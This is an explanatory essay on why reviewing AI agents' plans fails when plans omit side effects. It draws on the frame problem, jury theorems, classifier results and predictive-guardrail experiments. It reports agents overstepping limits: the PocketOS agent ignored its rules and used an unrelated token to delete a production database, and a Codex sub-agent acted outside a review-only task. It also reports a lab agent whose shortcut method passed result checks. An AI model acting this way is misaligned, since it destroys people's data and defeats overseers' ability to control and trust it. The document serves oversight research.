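When an agent writes a plan, it often can't know an effect exactly. It may not know how many people will receive a message until it has run a search, or what a new server's address will be until the server exists. A declared unknown is an entry in the plan where the agent states what it doesn't yet know. Terraform, a program that sets up cloud servers from configuration files, similarly marks values that will be available only after it makes the changes.

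If the agent had written "I have not checked whether other programs read these logs," many administrators would have thought of billing, or at least told the agent to check. When the plan doesn't mention other programs, the administrator can't tell whether the agent looked for them.

Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction in their verdicts on database changes. In one example, the agent marks invoice 4711 as paid, and a trigger (a rule that makes the database act automatically when a record changes) adds a notification that nobody approved, so the verdict is "diverged". If the system can't establish that it has observed every relevant change, the verdict is "indeterminate", even when every change it observed matches the approved ones. Similarly, an agent that has searched only half a server shouldn't present an empty list of affected programs as a finding that there are none.

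A declared unknown counts towards completeness if it is specific enough for the administrator to act on. "Deletes between 300 and 500 log files" covers any number in that range. "Other programs may lose data they need from these logs" is specific enough to cover the invoices. "There may be other effects" doesn't count, because it covers every possible effect and so is as useless as the plan that may change any file.

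A good entry identifies the step, limits what could happen and describes how the agent will respond to what it finds. In the strict version in *Soteria*, a plan can leave a computation to the language model at run time, but it has to include a condition that the result will satisfy. The system assumes this condition when it checks the plan in advance, then checks the result against it once the model has produced one. In the disk-space plan, the agent could have committed to deleting at most 500 files, all in one folder, and to stopping if any other program had read them in the past 40 days.

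*In Defense of Soundiness* argues that researchers should be similarly open about program analyses, stating which language features their tools ignore and how much this matters for the programs they analyse. It criticises claims that a tool is sound apart from a few features when almost every real program uses those features. The same criticism would apply to calling a plan "complete except for effects on other services" if the server's main job was to supply data to other services.

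### What a plan format can demand

A stricter format than free text can at least make a gap in a plan visible. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes an architecture for organisations that run many agents. For each step, a plan must list the types of ability needed, the inputs, the outputs and the "side-effect expectations". The system records the actual side effects separately, so that someone can compare them with the expected ones.

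The proposal is still a draft, without large-scale tests, and its own sample plan doesn't meet the requirement. The plan has four steps: retrieve the evidence in a customer's case, classify and summarise it, verify the citations and deliver the result. It includes checkpoints and instructions for handling failures, but no step lists any side effects. Delivering the result presumably means sending it to someone, and if the case involves confidential data, a reviewer would want to know who receives it.

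A program that accepts plans could enforce the requirement by rejecting blanks, so that the agent has to list the effects or write "none" or "unknown". If the agent leaves out the invoices and writes "none", the plan contains a false statement, which somebody can later check against the system's records. If it writes "unknown", the program can send the plan to a person or ask the agent to investigate further.

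*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and builds declared effects into a programming language for agents. The code for each agent or tool includes an upper limit on the operations it may request, and the compiler enforces that limit by checking the code before it runs. In one of the cases that motivated the language, a subordinate agent in Codex was supposed to review some code changes without altering anything, but it generated an unrelated image and saved it outside the repository, the folder that holds the project's code. Anyone who looked only at the repository would have found it unchanged. A limit on all the operations the agent could request would have ruled out the image, wherever it was saved.

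These limits apply to types of operation, such as reading a repository or applying a patch. A disk-space plan in this form could declare "delete files" and "restart service" and pass every check without mentioning invoices. Sharma and Shah acknowledge a similar weakness in their proposal. Their system uses declared side effects to determine which actions are consequential, so they advise against relying on declarations alone when the stakes are high.

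## Why a missing effect defeats the review

Suppose two administrators receive the disk-space plan on the same morning, word for word the same. On one server the billing job needs the old logs, and on the other nothing does. One administrator should stop the agent and the other should let it go ahead, but the plan gives them no way to tell which of them is which. The argument that an omission defeats the review generalises this case. It has three premises:

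1. The review depends only on the plan.
2. The same plan can describe a harmful execution and a harmless one.
3. The same input gets the same verdict, or the same odds of one.

It follows that a reviewer approves the harmful execution exactly as often as the harmless one. If a is the probability that the reviewer approves this particular text, then

P(approve | harmful) = P(approve | harmless) = a.

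A stricter reviewer has a lower a and a laxer one has a higher a, but no reviewer can make the two sides differ, because both servers give the reviewer the same text. This is true even if the reviewer is careful and brilliant.

Such matching pairs are easy to find. Anthropic points out that the same code upload can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the repository is private or public. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 pairs of coding tasks in which the same request and command damage a file in one workspace but do no harm in the other. The plans in such a pair will differ only if they are complete. A complete plan would mention the invoices wherever the deletion could affect them, so the plan for the billing server would differ from the other one.

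Verdicts on the same plan can vary, because people have moods and language models are partly random, but this doesn't undermine the premise about verdicts as long as the variation is unrelated to the harm. An administrator who is stricter in the last week of the month, just before billing runs, would refuse the harmful deletion a little more often, but only because her strictness depends on the date, which is relevant to the harm and missing from the plan. Such a case is an objection to the claim that the review depends only on the plan, and nearly all the real disagreement is about that claim.

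### A thousand identical plans

In this example, 1,000 plans have the same text, and 20 of them will cause a harm that the text omits. The table gives average results for several ways of reviewing them. Each individual reviewer approves 90% of plans at random, independently of the other reviewers.

| Review | Harmful plans approved (of 20) | Harmless plans refused (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 20 | 0 |
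| One reviewer | 18 | 98 |
| Five reviewers, majority decides | 19.8 | 8 |
| Five reviewers, all must approve | 12 | 401 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 980 |

If all five must approve, a plan has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting through, whether or not it is harmful. The company stops eight harmful plans but also refuses 401 harmless ones.

In every row, the review blocks 49 harmless tasks for each harm it stops. In every row with any approvals, 2% of the approved plans are harmful, the same rate as with no review, so approval gives no information about the omitted effect. The company can therefore decide what to do without reading the plans. It should refuse all 1,000 if one harm is more than 49 times as bad for the company as refusing a harmless task, and approve them all if it is less than 49 times as bad.

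A reviewer whose input contains the relevant facts can do far better than this. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code's two-stage classifier, the first stage, a fast filter instructed to err on the side of blocking, missed 6.6% of the 52 overstepping actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. When the slower second stage re-examined the actions the filter had flagged, false blocks fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. Here too, changing the strictness reduced one error and increased the other. But a reviewer choosing at random would have to block 83% of ordinary actions to stop 83% of the overstepping ones, while the classifier stopped the same share and blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

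### Several reviewers with the same plan

A company that distrusts any single check can use several. A script searches the disk-space plan for dangerous words, a second model criticises it, the administrator approves it, and an auditor reads the archived copy a month later. The script finds "delete" in the plan for each server. The model may draw on a lot of information about what tends to go wrong when people delete logs, but all of it applies equally to both servers. If all four checks rely only on the plan, they all lack the fact it omits.

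Dietrich and List (2002) proved a general version of this for juries in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each juror is right more than half the time and the jurors err independently, a large enough jury's majority is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List changed one assumption, so that the truth can influence the votes only through one body of evidence that all the jurors share. Each juror is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority verdict approaches the ideal observer's, and the probability that it is correct approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. For example, if the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, a larger jury would be no less likely to convict that person.

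The text of the 20 harmful plans is misleading evidence, because an ideal reader who thinks a 2% risk acceptable would approve the plans after reading it. Adding competent reviewers and taking a majority vote can therefore lead to more harmful plans being approved. One reviewer approves 18 of the 20, and a majority of five approves nearly all of them.

The journal version, Dietrich and List (2004), also shows that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt, depending on how much certainty "beyond reasonable doubt" requires. The reviewers in the example can be at most 98% sure that a plan is harmless, so if company policy demands 99%, no number of signatures on the same plan will meet that standard.

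The five independent reviewers in the table are also a generous assumption. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choose the better of two answers on 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. The number of independent judges that n correlated judges are worth is roughly

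n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three it comes to 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine models were wrong, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and better methods of combining the votes recovered little of the loss.

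The judges in both experiments had the material they needed and still made the same mistakes. Correcting these shared errors would not supply the missing fact. Five reviewers who tend to refuse the same plans would let through between 59% and 90% of the 1,000, again at the same rate for both kinds. Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing strong and weak models, which is sensible for a panel that judges answers. A more varied panel can help with the billing job only if one of its members has heard of it.

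An auditor benefits from hindsight only by looking at something besides the archive. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a case from a biology laboratory that was testing agents. The task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging the speeds for each fly and then across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. A check of the numbers couldn't distinguish this unsound method from a sound one. The team found the problem when they reviewed how the agent had reached its result.

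### What a reviewer knows already

Reviewers can catch a side effect that the plan omits if they already know about it. An administrator who set up the billing job, for example, doesn't need a plan to mention it. In that case, the review no longer depends only on the plan. Suppose the reviewers of the 1,000 plans happen to know about the danger in 8 of the 20 harmful cases and approve everything else. They stop 8 harms and refuse no harmless tasks. Without that knowledge, they could stop 8 harms only by being stricter with every plan, and they would have to refuse 392 harmless tasks as well.

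The knowledge has to be about the particular server, though. Many administrators know that companies sometimes calculate bills from logs, but that applies equally to the harmless server and the harmful one. It may lead them to be more cautious with every plan that deletes logs, or to go and check. Only a specific fact, such as which folder the billing job reads, lets the administrator refuse the plan for one server and approve the identical plan for the other.

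Reviewers may also fail to think of an omitted effect that they know about. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams that grouped the possible reasons a car won't start into categories. Some versions left out whole categories. Experienced garage mechanics, like students, were largely insensitive to the gaps. The mechanics presumably knew about the missing causes, but an orderly diagram didn't prompt them to look for more. The participants were estimating probabilities, so the study isn't a direct test of approving plans. But a plan with three tidy steps is at least as orderly as those diagrams, and the administrator reading it is usually in more of a hurry.

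### Looking beyond the plan

A reviewer can also find facts that the plan doesn't contain by opening the server's configuration files and searching for programs that use the log folder, which is more dependable than relying on memory. GitHub's critic probably caught the broken email confirmation in the same way. Another way to find such facts is a trial run in an isolated copy.

Anthropic now gives its classifier more facts about an action's surroundings. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives the current state of the repository, and before an upload it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, had spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more of this context, and the share of attacks it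 missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Most of the gain came from supplying facts about the surroundings, which fits the argument here, but these were deliberate attacks, so the figures don't carry over to an agent that honestly overlooks a billing job.

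Inspection has two drawbacks, one of which is the work it takes. An agent saves less time if the reviewer has to repeat its investigation, and the records of what an agent did can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

The other drawback is that an inspection can miss the side effect too. If the billing job runs on a different machine and collects the logs over the network, a search of this server's files may find nothing. The administrator then has the same plan and inspection report as they would for a server where the plan would do no harm. A reviewer can't tell two situations apart if everything they have seen is the same in both. More inspection makes such matches rarer, but how much rarer depends on whether the reviewer looks where the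 situations differ.

### Suspicion and refusal

A careful reader might also notice that the plan doesn't mention who uses the logs, and treat the silence as a bad sign. Economists argue that buyers should treat a seller's silence the same way. If sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it, the seller with the best goods will prove it. Buyers will then suspect everyone who stays silent, so the next best seller will speak up too, and so on down to the worst.

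*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which people with private information tended to disclose it when it was favourable and withhold it when it was not. Many recipients were not sceptical enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. An administrator who approves plans gets very little feedback, because the invoices fail weeks later and somebody then has to trace the failure back to a deletion.

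The case for suspicion is also weaker for agents than for these sellers, because an agent may not know about the effect it omits. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that the reasoning fails if some sellers have no information and can't prove it, because sellers with bad news can then stay silent and pass for uninformed ones. Similarly, an agent that never searched for users of the logs writes the same plan as an agent that found the billing job and left it out.

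Reviewers still have some reason to be suspicious of plans that don't mention who uses the data, since these may well be riskier. Suppose 5% of them turn out to be harmful, compared with 1% of plans that include a search for who uses the data. Refusing all the plans without this information would block 19 harmless tasks for each harmful one, compared with 99 for the plans that include a search, so it makes sense to be stricter with the first group. But within that group, the reviewer still can't tell the harmful plans from the harmless ones.

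Refusing whenever unsure is the clearest example of blocking harmless plans to stop harmful ones. A reviewer who has only the text is equally unsure about all 1,000 plans, so the policy refuses all of them without detecting which ones omit a side effect. This may be the right policy when the possible harm is terrible, as with commands that could erase a hospital's records.

A refusal is much more useful when it comes with a question. If the administrator sends the plan back and tells the agent to find out what reads these logs first, the agent has to investigate, and the next version may contain the missing fact. But if the agent only rereads its plan and replies that it knows of no other effects, the reviewer has learned almost nothing.

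The administrator can also reduce the harm without telling the two kinds of plan apart, by approving the plan on condition that the agent copies the logs elsewhere before deleting them. Applying this condition to all 1,000 plans requires making 1,000 copies and may prevent most of the 20 harms. The argument about matching plans doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the choice between approving and rejecting a plan. But each precaution protects against a particular kind of harm, which somebody has to think of in advance. Copying the old logs, for example, doesn't help with the two minutes in which the logging service records no events.

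### How much of the review survives

When a plan omits an effect, a review based on the plan alone makes the harmful case no less likely to go ahead than the harmless one. The review is still useful for what the plan does contain. An administrator who reads the three steps can notice that the agent has chosen the wrong folder, that a restart at midday is a bad idea, or that the user wanted a bigger disk rather than fewer logs.

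Reviewing an incomplete plan is still useful, but better reviewers would not solve the problem of omitted side effects.

Approving a plan that omits an effect can even do damage. If the approval also switches the agent to a mode with fewer prompts, the agent is freer to cause effects that nobody has considered. And when the invoices fail, the administrator is on record as having approved the plan. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zones" for people who end up taking the blame for failures that others shaped. They argue that people can't intervene effectively unless they know enough about the system and can see enough of what it is doing, and that designers often provide an approval button but neglect these two conditions.

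### Omission and inattention

This failure is easily mistaken for a more familiar one, in which reviewers approve actions without paying attention. In its post on building auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts (its later figure was 97%) and that people who see many prompts stop looking closely at what they approve. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so the percentage alone doesn't prove carelessness. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because most of them approved a dangerous command that was shown on the screen.

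A tester who had read that command properly could have refused it, but even a careful administrator could not have found the billing job in a plan that didn't mention it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 plans list a harmful effect, and the reviewer reads half of the plans with care and approves the rest unread. On average the reviewer stops 10 harms, and would stop all 20 by reading every plan. If the same 20 plans omit the effect, a reviewer who relies on the text and approves anything that looks sensible stops none of the harms, even by reading every plan.

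Reviewer fatigue and missing effects also need different remedies, which can conflict. Fewer prompts, shorter plans and more breaks all help a tired reader, but an agent that has to shorten its plan may cut the line about billing. A longer plan has room for that line, though a tired administrator may scroll past it. Replacing the person with a model removes the fatigue, and in Anthropic's experiment the classifier's performance stayed level regardless of session length. But a model that receives only the plan still cannot detect the billing job if the plan omits it.

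Approval rates don't show which failure a company has. If training lowers the rate from 93% to 80%, reviewers may be catching more of the harms that plans list, or just refusing more plans of every kind. To count omissions, someone has to compare the plans with what happened when the agents carried them out.

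## Effects the agent does not foresee

The agent in the disk-space case probably left the billing job out of its plan because it didn't know the job existed. Even an honest agent can declare only the effects it knows about. A careful agent will know about more of them, but working out everything an action changes is one of the oldest problems in AI, and even a carefully prepared plan can be incomplete.

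### What an action changes and what it leaves alone

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969, while trying to express a robot's knowledge in formal logic. Suppose a robot opens the door of a room where a lamp is off. The programmer has written a rule that the door is open after this action. Anyone can see that the lamp will still be off, but the logic doesn't imply this, because the rule covers only the door. The programmer has to add a second rule, called a frame axiom, that opening the door leaves the lamp as it was. A world with 100 actions and 1,000 facts has 100,000 action-fact pairs, and nearly all of them need a frame axiom, because most actions leave most things unchanged.

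One early remedy was to have the program assume as few changes as possible. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in 1987 how this can fail. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits a while and fires it at a turkey. We expect the turkey to die, which is one change. But if the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait, the turkey would survive, and that is also only one change. Assuming the fewest changes therefore doesn't favor the expected outcome.

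A later solution needs only one rule for each fact:

true after the action = the action makes it true, or (it was true before and the action does not make it false).

An administrator who reads a three-step plan assumes that everything else will stay as it was. Plans couldn't be short without this assumption, but it turns a gap in the agent's knowledge into a false conclusion. Suppose the agent lists the facts that "delete the old logs" will make false but leaves out "billing can calculate this month's invoices" because it doesn't know that billing needs those logs. The assumption then implies that billing will work as before, rather than leaving the question open.

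The ramification problem is how to derive an action's indirect effects. Suppose a robot pushes a table with a cup on it across the room. The rule for pushing updates only the table's position, so the program concludes that the cup has stayed where it was, in mid-air. The programmer could add cups to the rule, but would then have to add plates, the tablecloth and the coffee in the cup. It is easier to write one general constraint, that things on a table move with it, and let the program derive the indirect effects.

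A constraint alone may not determine an action's side effects. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when two switches are both closed. One is already closed, and a robot closes the other. The constraint holds if the lamp comes on, but it also holds if the first switch springs open and the lamp stays dark. To predict that the lamp will come on, the program's model must specify that the switches control the lamp and not the other way round.

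Today's language models have no trouble with cups and lamps, which work the same way everywhere, but they have much more trouble with constraints that hold in only one place. To predict that deleting the logs will affect the invoices, the agent needs to know that a billing job reads this particular folder at the end of the month. The inference is easy once the agent knows this, but otherwise it can conclude only that something might need the logs, however long it reasons about them.

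### What no analysis can decide

Many plans include a step that runs a program, such as a clean-up script that somebody else wrote. The agent can read the script first, but no method can correctly predict from the code what every program will do. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to nearly every question about what programs compute.

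No checker can take any program and always answer correctly whether running it would delete the customer database. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would quit if the checker predicted a deletion and delete the database if the checker predicted none, so the checker would be wrong either way.

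It is possible to build a checker whose only mistakes are listing deletions that would not happen. It could list a deletion whenever the script contains a command that might delete something, without working out whether a run would reach that command. A script that deletes files only when the disk is 99% full would get the entry "may delete files" even on a server whose disk is half empty. Program analysts call such a checker sound because it misses no deletion in the code it covers, but its list is less precise.

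The theorem probably matters less in practice than it seems to. It rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but most scripts that agents run are short and simple. It also doesn't prevent anyone from finding out what a program does in its first minute by running it for that long in an exact copy of its environment.

In the disk-space case, the deletion command is very simple. A perfect analysis of it would give an exact list of the deleted files but nothing about invoices, because the billing job isn't part of the command. The agent usually lacks knowledge of the system around the command, and no theorem prevents it from getting that knowledge.

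### What a learned model might add

In the position paper that defined side effects for automated planners, Klassen and colleagues argue that models learned from data make omissions more likely but also offer a partial remedy. When one person writes both the goal and the planner's model of the world by hand, the two tend to fit together, and the person has had to think about each fact in the model. Someone who uses a learned model may not know which facts it contains. An untrained user may also expect the planner to fill in the obvious, such as not injuring anyone. Such people will write goals that leave more out.

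The remedy is a large learned model. A general-purpose one may well represent whether the vase in the hallway is broken, even if the user never thought about the vase. The planner can then detect that its route would break the vase, and either choose another route or ask the user.

This works only if the model can represent the side effect and predicts it correctly. If the model wrongly treats breaking the vase as impossible, the planner will produce a plan that appears to have no side effects, and the robot will break the vase anyway. The paper reports no experiments with learned models, and the group built the worlds in its earlier tests by hand, with the relevant facts already in them. The paper recommends training models on more of an action's effects than a particular objective requires.

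The disk-space agent did not foresee the side effect because it lacked an accurate picture of one server, not because it had no way to represent the effect. A large language model has a vocabulary rich enough to describe billing jobs, invoices and log folders, and it can explain at length how deleting logs might hurt a company.

Klassen and colleagues also discuss a method that doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, in which the planner offers several plans and the user picks one. A user who knows about an effect that the model can't represent may then avoid it just by choosing a suitable plan, but has to read all the plans first. An administrator choosing between deleting the logs, compressing them and moving them to cheaper storage might well pick one of the last two out of ordinary caution, and billing would probably keep working.

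### The PocketOS deletion

The deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies, shows how much can depend on one wrong belief an agent holds about its environment. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the founder, Crane, describes an agent working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into credentials that didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which is a disk in the cloud, at the hosting company Railway. It needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent a single request containing the volume's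 identifier, and nine seconds later the production database, the one customers were using, was gone.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether other environments used the same volume, and it had not read Railway's documentation. This reply fits the events, but it is weak evidence about what led to the deletion, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. In Railway's own description of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab similarly writes that agents often don't know the difference between production and staging, or have it wrong.

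The two companies agree that the token could do far more than its job required, but they disagree about why. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access, including tokens limited to a single project, and writes that the token in this case had the broadest level. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

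Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane wrote that the volume-level backups were deleted with the volume and that the newest backup he could recover was three months old. Railway's documentation page *Backups* supports the first claim: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

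At first the data seemed lost. When Crane published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. PocketOS had restored the three-month-old backup, and Crane had spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as people arrived to collect their cars.

Railway then recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that both sides confirmed the recovery and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said it took 30 minutes, counted from when his team connected with Crane rather than from the deletion.

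Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, but its article doesn't mention the later restoration and seems to have been written before it. Neither Crane nor Railway says how many records were recovered, so the claim of a full recovery relies on Railway's statement.

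A similar mistake seems to have happened in July. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("'The database is destroyed. I am to blame'") that Claude Opus 5 confused a production environment with a test one and destroyed a database. Backups saved only part of the data.

### What an honest plan would have said

Crane doesn't mention a plan for the deletion, but suppose Cursor had required one and the agent had written exactly what it believed: "Delete the staging volume, using the Railway token in the project files, to clear the credential mismatch. This affects only staging."

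This plan is honest but badly incomplete. People keep a staging environment so they can break things in it, and Crane would therefore have had little reason to object to losing its volume. He knew better than anyone how much the rental companies depended on the production database on a Saturday morning, but nothing in the plan would have prompted him to think about production.

| Effect missing from the plan | What the agent needed to know | Where it could have found out |
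|---|---|---|
| The production database is gone | Production used this volume | The settings of the service that used the volume |
| The volume's backups are gone, or at least out of reach | Deleting a volume deletes its backups | A line in Railway's documentation |
| PocketOS can't undo the deletion | The 48-hour undo period in the dashboard didn't apply to requests through the API | Possibly only from Railway |
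| Rental companies can't find their bookings | They depend on this database every day | Crane |

The line about backups is the kind of constraint needed to solve the ramification problem. An agent can use it to infer that if the volume is lost, the backups are lost too. Unless the agent has read that line, it will assume that the backups stay where they are.

The lack of an undo is the hardest of these effects to foresee. A diligent agent might have read that Railway keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, assumed this covered its own request, and written "reversible for two days" in the plan. That would have been false, though a reasonable inference from how the dashboard worked.

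The agent at PocketOS was not diligent. By its own account, it ignored an instruction never to run destructive commands without an explicit request, and checking the volume's settings might have stopped it. The incident is good evidence that an agent's wrong guess about its environment can be disastrous, but we can learn little from it about how often careful agents make such guesses.

Review might also have prevented the harm because the plan names the token. A founder who read that the agent planned to delete a volume with a token meant for web domains could have refused for that reason alone. Crane wrote that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do.

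### Asking another model to predict the effects

A second prediction might help when the agent can't foresee an effect. A "world model" predicts what an action will do to its surroundings, and a "predictive guardrail" uses such predictions to warn or stop an agent before it acts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much these guardrails help, in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*.

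Four models acted as agents in two simulated settings. One was digital office work, with rules about which tools and data the agent could use, and the other was household work for a robot. The researchers compared three ways of using predictions:

- With *No Prediction*, the agent simply acted.
- With *Prediction-Informed*, the agent could consult a predictor before acting and was free to ignore the answer.
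- With *Prediction-Constrained*, a guard had the predictor check the agent's actions, blocked those with too high a predicted risk and made the agent propose something else.

In the main comparison, the same model acted and made the predictions. The table gives the results for office work, on scales from 0 to 100. The safety score falls when an agent oversteps its limits on tools, data or the flow of information.

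| Acting model | Safety, no prediction | Safety, informed | Safety, constrained | Completion, no prediction | Completion, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The guard that could block actions made all four agents safer at office work, though two completed noticeably less of it. Optional advice made two of the four slightly less safe. In the household tasks, the guard raised Gemini's rate of confirmed safe successes from 20% to 33%, but the rate fell by less than two points for two of the other agents and by seven points for the third.

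Blocking also increases the amount of text that a model processes. Providers measure this text in word fragments, confusingly also called tokens. The guard raised the average office task from about 135,000 fragments to 850,000, or 6.31 times as many. In the household tasks, the factor was 3.15.

When consulting the predictor was optional, the agents often did not use it. GPT-5.6-Terra consulted it in a quarter of the office tasks and none of the household tasks. In the office tasks, agents nearly always changed their planned action after consulting it, but the recorded rate of unsafe actions becoming safe was between 0% and 20%.

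### How far ahead the predictions reach

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately from the agents. Seven prediction models received recordings of simulated runs up to some point and had to judge whether the next action would break a safety rule. They then had to judge actions further ahead, as far as the sixth in office work and the third in household work. The most relevant score here is

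recall = risky actions that the predictor flagged / all risky actions.

For several of the models, recall dropped sharply after the first action, while accuracy, the share of all judgements that were right, stayed fairly stable. Accuracy can stay high despite such a failure because most actions are harmless. If 5% of actions are risky, a predictor that never warns is 95% accurate and has a recall of zero. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, had comparatively stable recall on office tasks when it judged the later action directly instead of simulating the steps in between.

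These results don't apply directly to reviewing plans. The predictor in the experiment had to guess both what the agent would do next and whether it would be risky. A plan would have supplied at least the first, which should make reviewing a plan easier. But every judgement in the test concerned one of the agent's own actions and a known set of safety rules. The invoices fail weeks after the disk-space agent has finished, in a program it never touched, so a test of this kind wouldn't count that failure as a missed prediction.

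### Corrupted predictions

The researchers then corrupted the predictions in five ways to test whether the agents depended on their content. In one test with Qwen, they replaced the predictor's explanations with irrelevant text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. The safety score rose from 85.1 with the real explanations to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

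Four of the five alterations damaged the explanation but kept the predictor's judgement of whether the action was risky, so the guard could still act on that judgement. The result suggests that the blocking produced much of the safety gain and that Qwen's understanding of the reasons contributed little, but it doesn't show that the predictions were worthless. Gemini seems to have made some use of the explanations, because removing them, garbling them or replacing them with irrelevant text lowered both its safety and its completion scores.

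The fifth alteration reversed the judgement, so the guard tended to block actions predicted to be safe and allow those predicted to be risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1 and its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. The safety scores were high because an agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules.

Some runs show how a prediction can make matters worse. In one, an agent consulted the predictor before filing a compliance report because the filing was irreversible. The predictor found no violations, and the agent took this as confirmation and filed the report. The benchmark recorded a breach of a data-access rule.

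In another run, a robot was about to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and the predictor recommended switching off the strip, but the simulation didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The robot poured the water and failed the safety check.

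A plan that came with such a prediction could easily mislead its reviewer. If the disk-space plan had included the line "predicted effects on other programs: none", the administrator would have had a reason to stop wondering about them, even though the prediction would probably have rested on the same information as the plan. Using a different model to predict doesn't necessarily help. When Zhao and colleagues kept Qwen as the agent and used Gemini or DeepSeek to predict, optional advice still lowered Qwen's safety score by five to six points.

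Predictions may be more useful for suggesting what to check. A model asked what might depend on a company's old logs will very likely mention billing, security audits and fault-finding, because those are common uses. The agent can then look for each of them on the server before it writes the plan. The predictor doesn't have to be accurate, because a wrong suggestion only leads to an unnecessary search. If the agent can't complete a search, for instance because it has no access to the billing system, it can at least list that possible use in the plan as a declared unknown.

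## What tools say about their own effects

An agent learns in training what a standard command for deleting files does. It also uses tools it didn't encounter in training, such as a company's ordering system, and its only information about them may be what their makers have written. If a calendar tool's description doesn't mention that moving a meeting emails everyone invited, the agent's plan will probably omit the emails too.

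Agents usually connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called an MCP server offers the tools. The host, the application the agent runs in, connects to the server and receives a list with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. The model receives this list but not the code behind the tools.

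### Four hints

Since March 2025, a server has been able to add four hints to each tool, all of them optional.

| Hint | What it tells the host | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | Its changes may remove or overwrite things, not just add to them | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the call with the same inputs changes nothing more | No |
| Open-world | The tool deals with systems or people outside a closed domain | Yes |

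Deleting a file is destructive but idempotent, because a second attempt finds nothing to delete. Sending an email only adds a message, so a server could accurately mark it as non-destructive, but it is not idempotent, because a repeated call sends a second copy.

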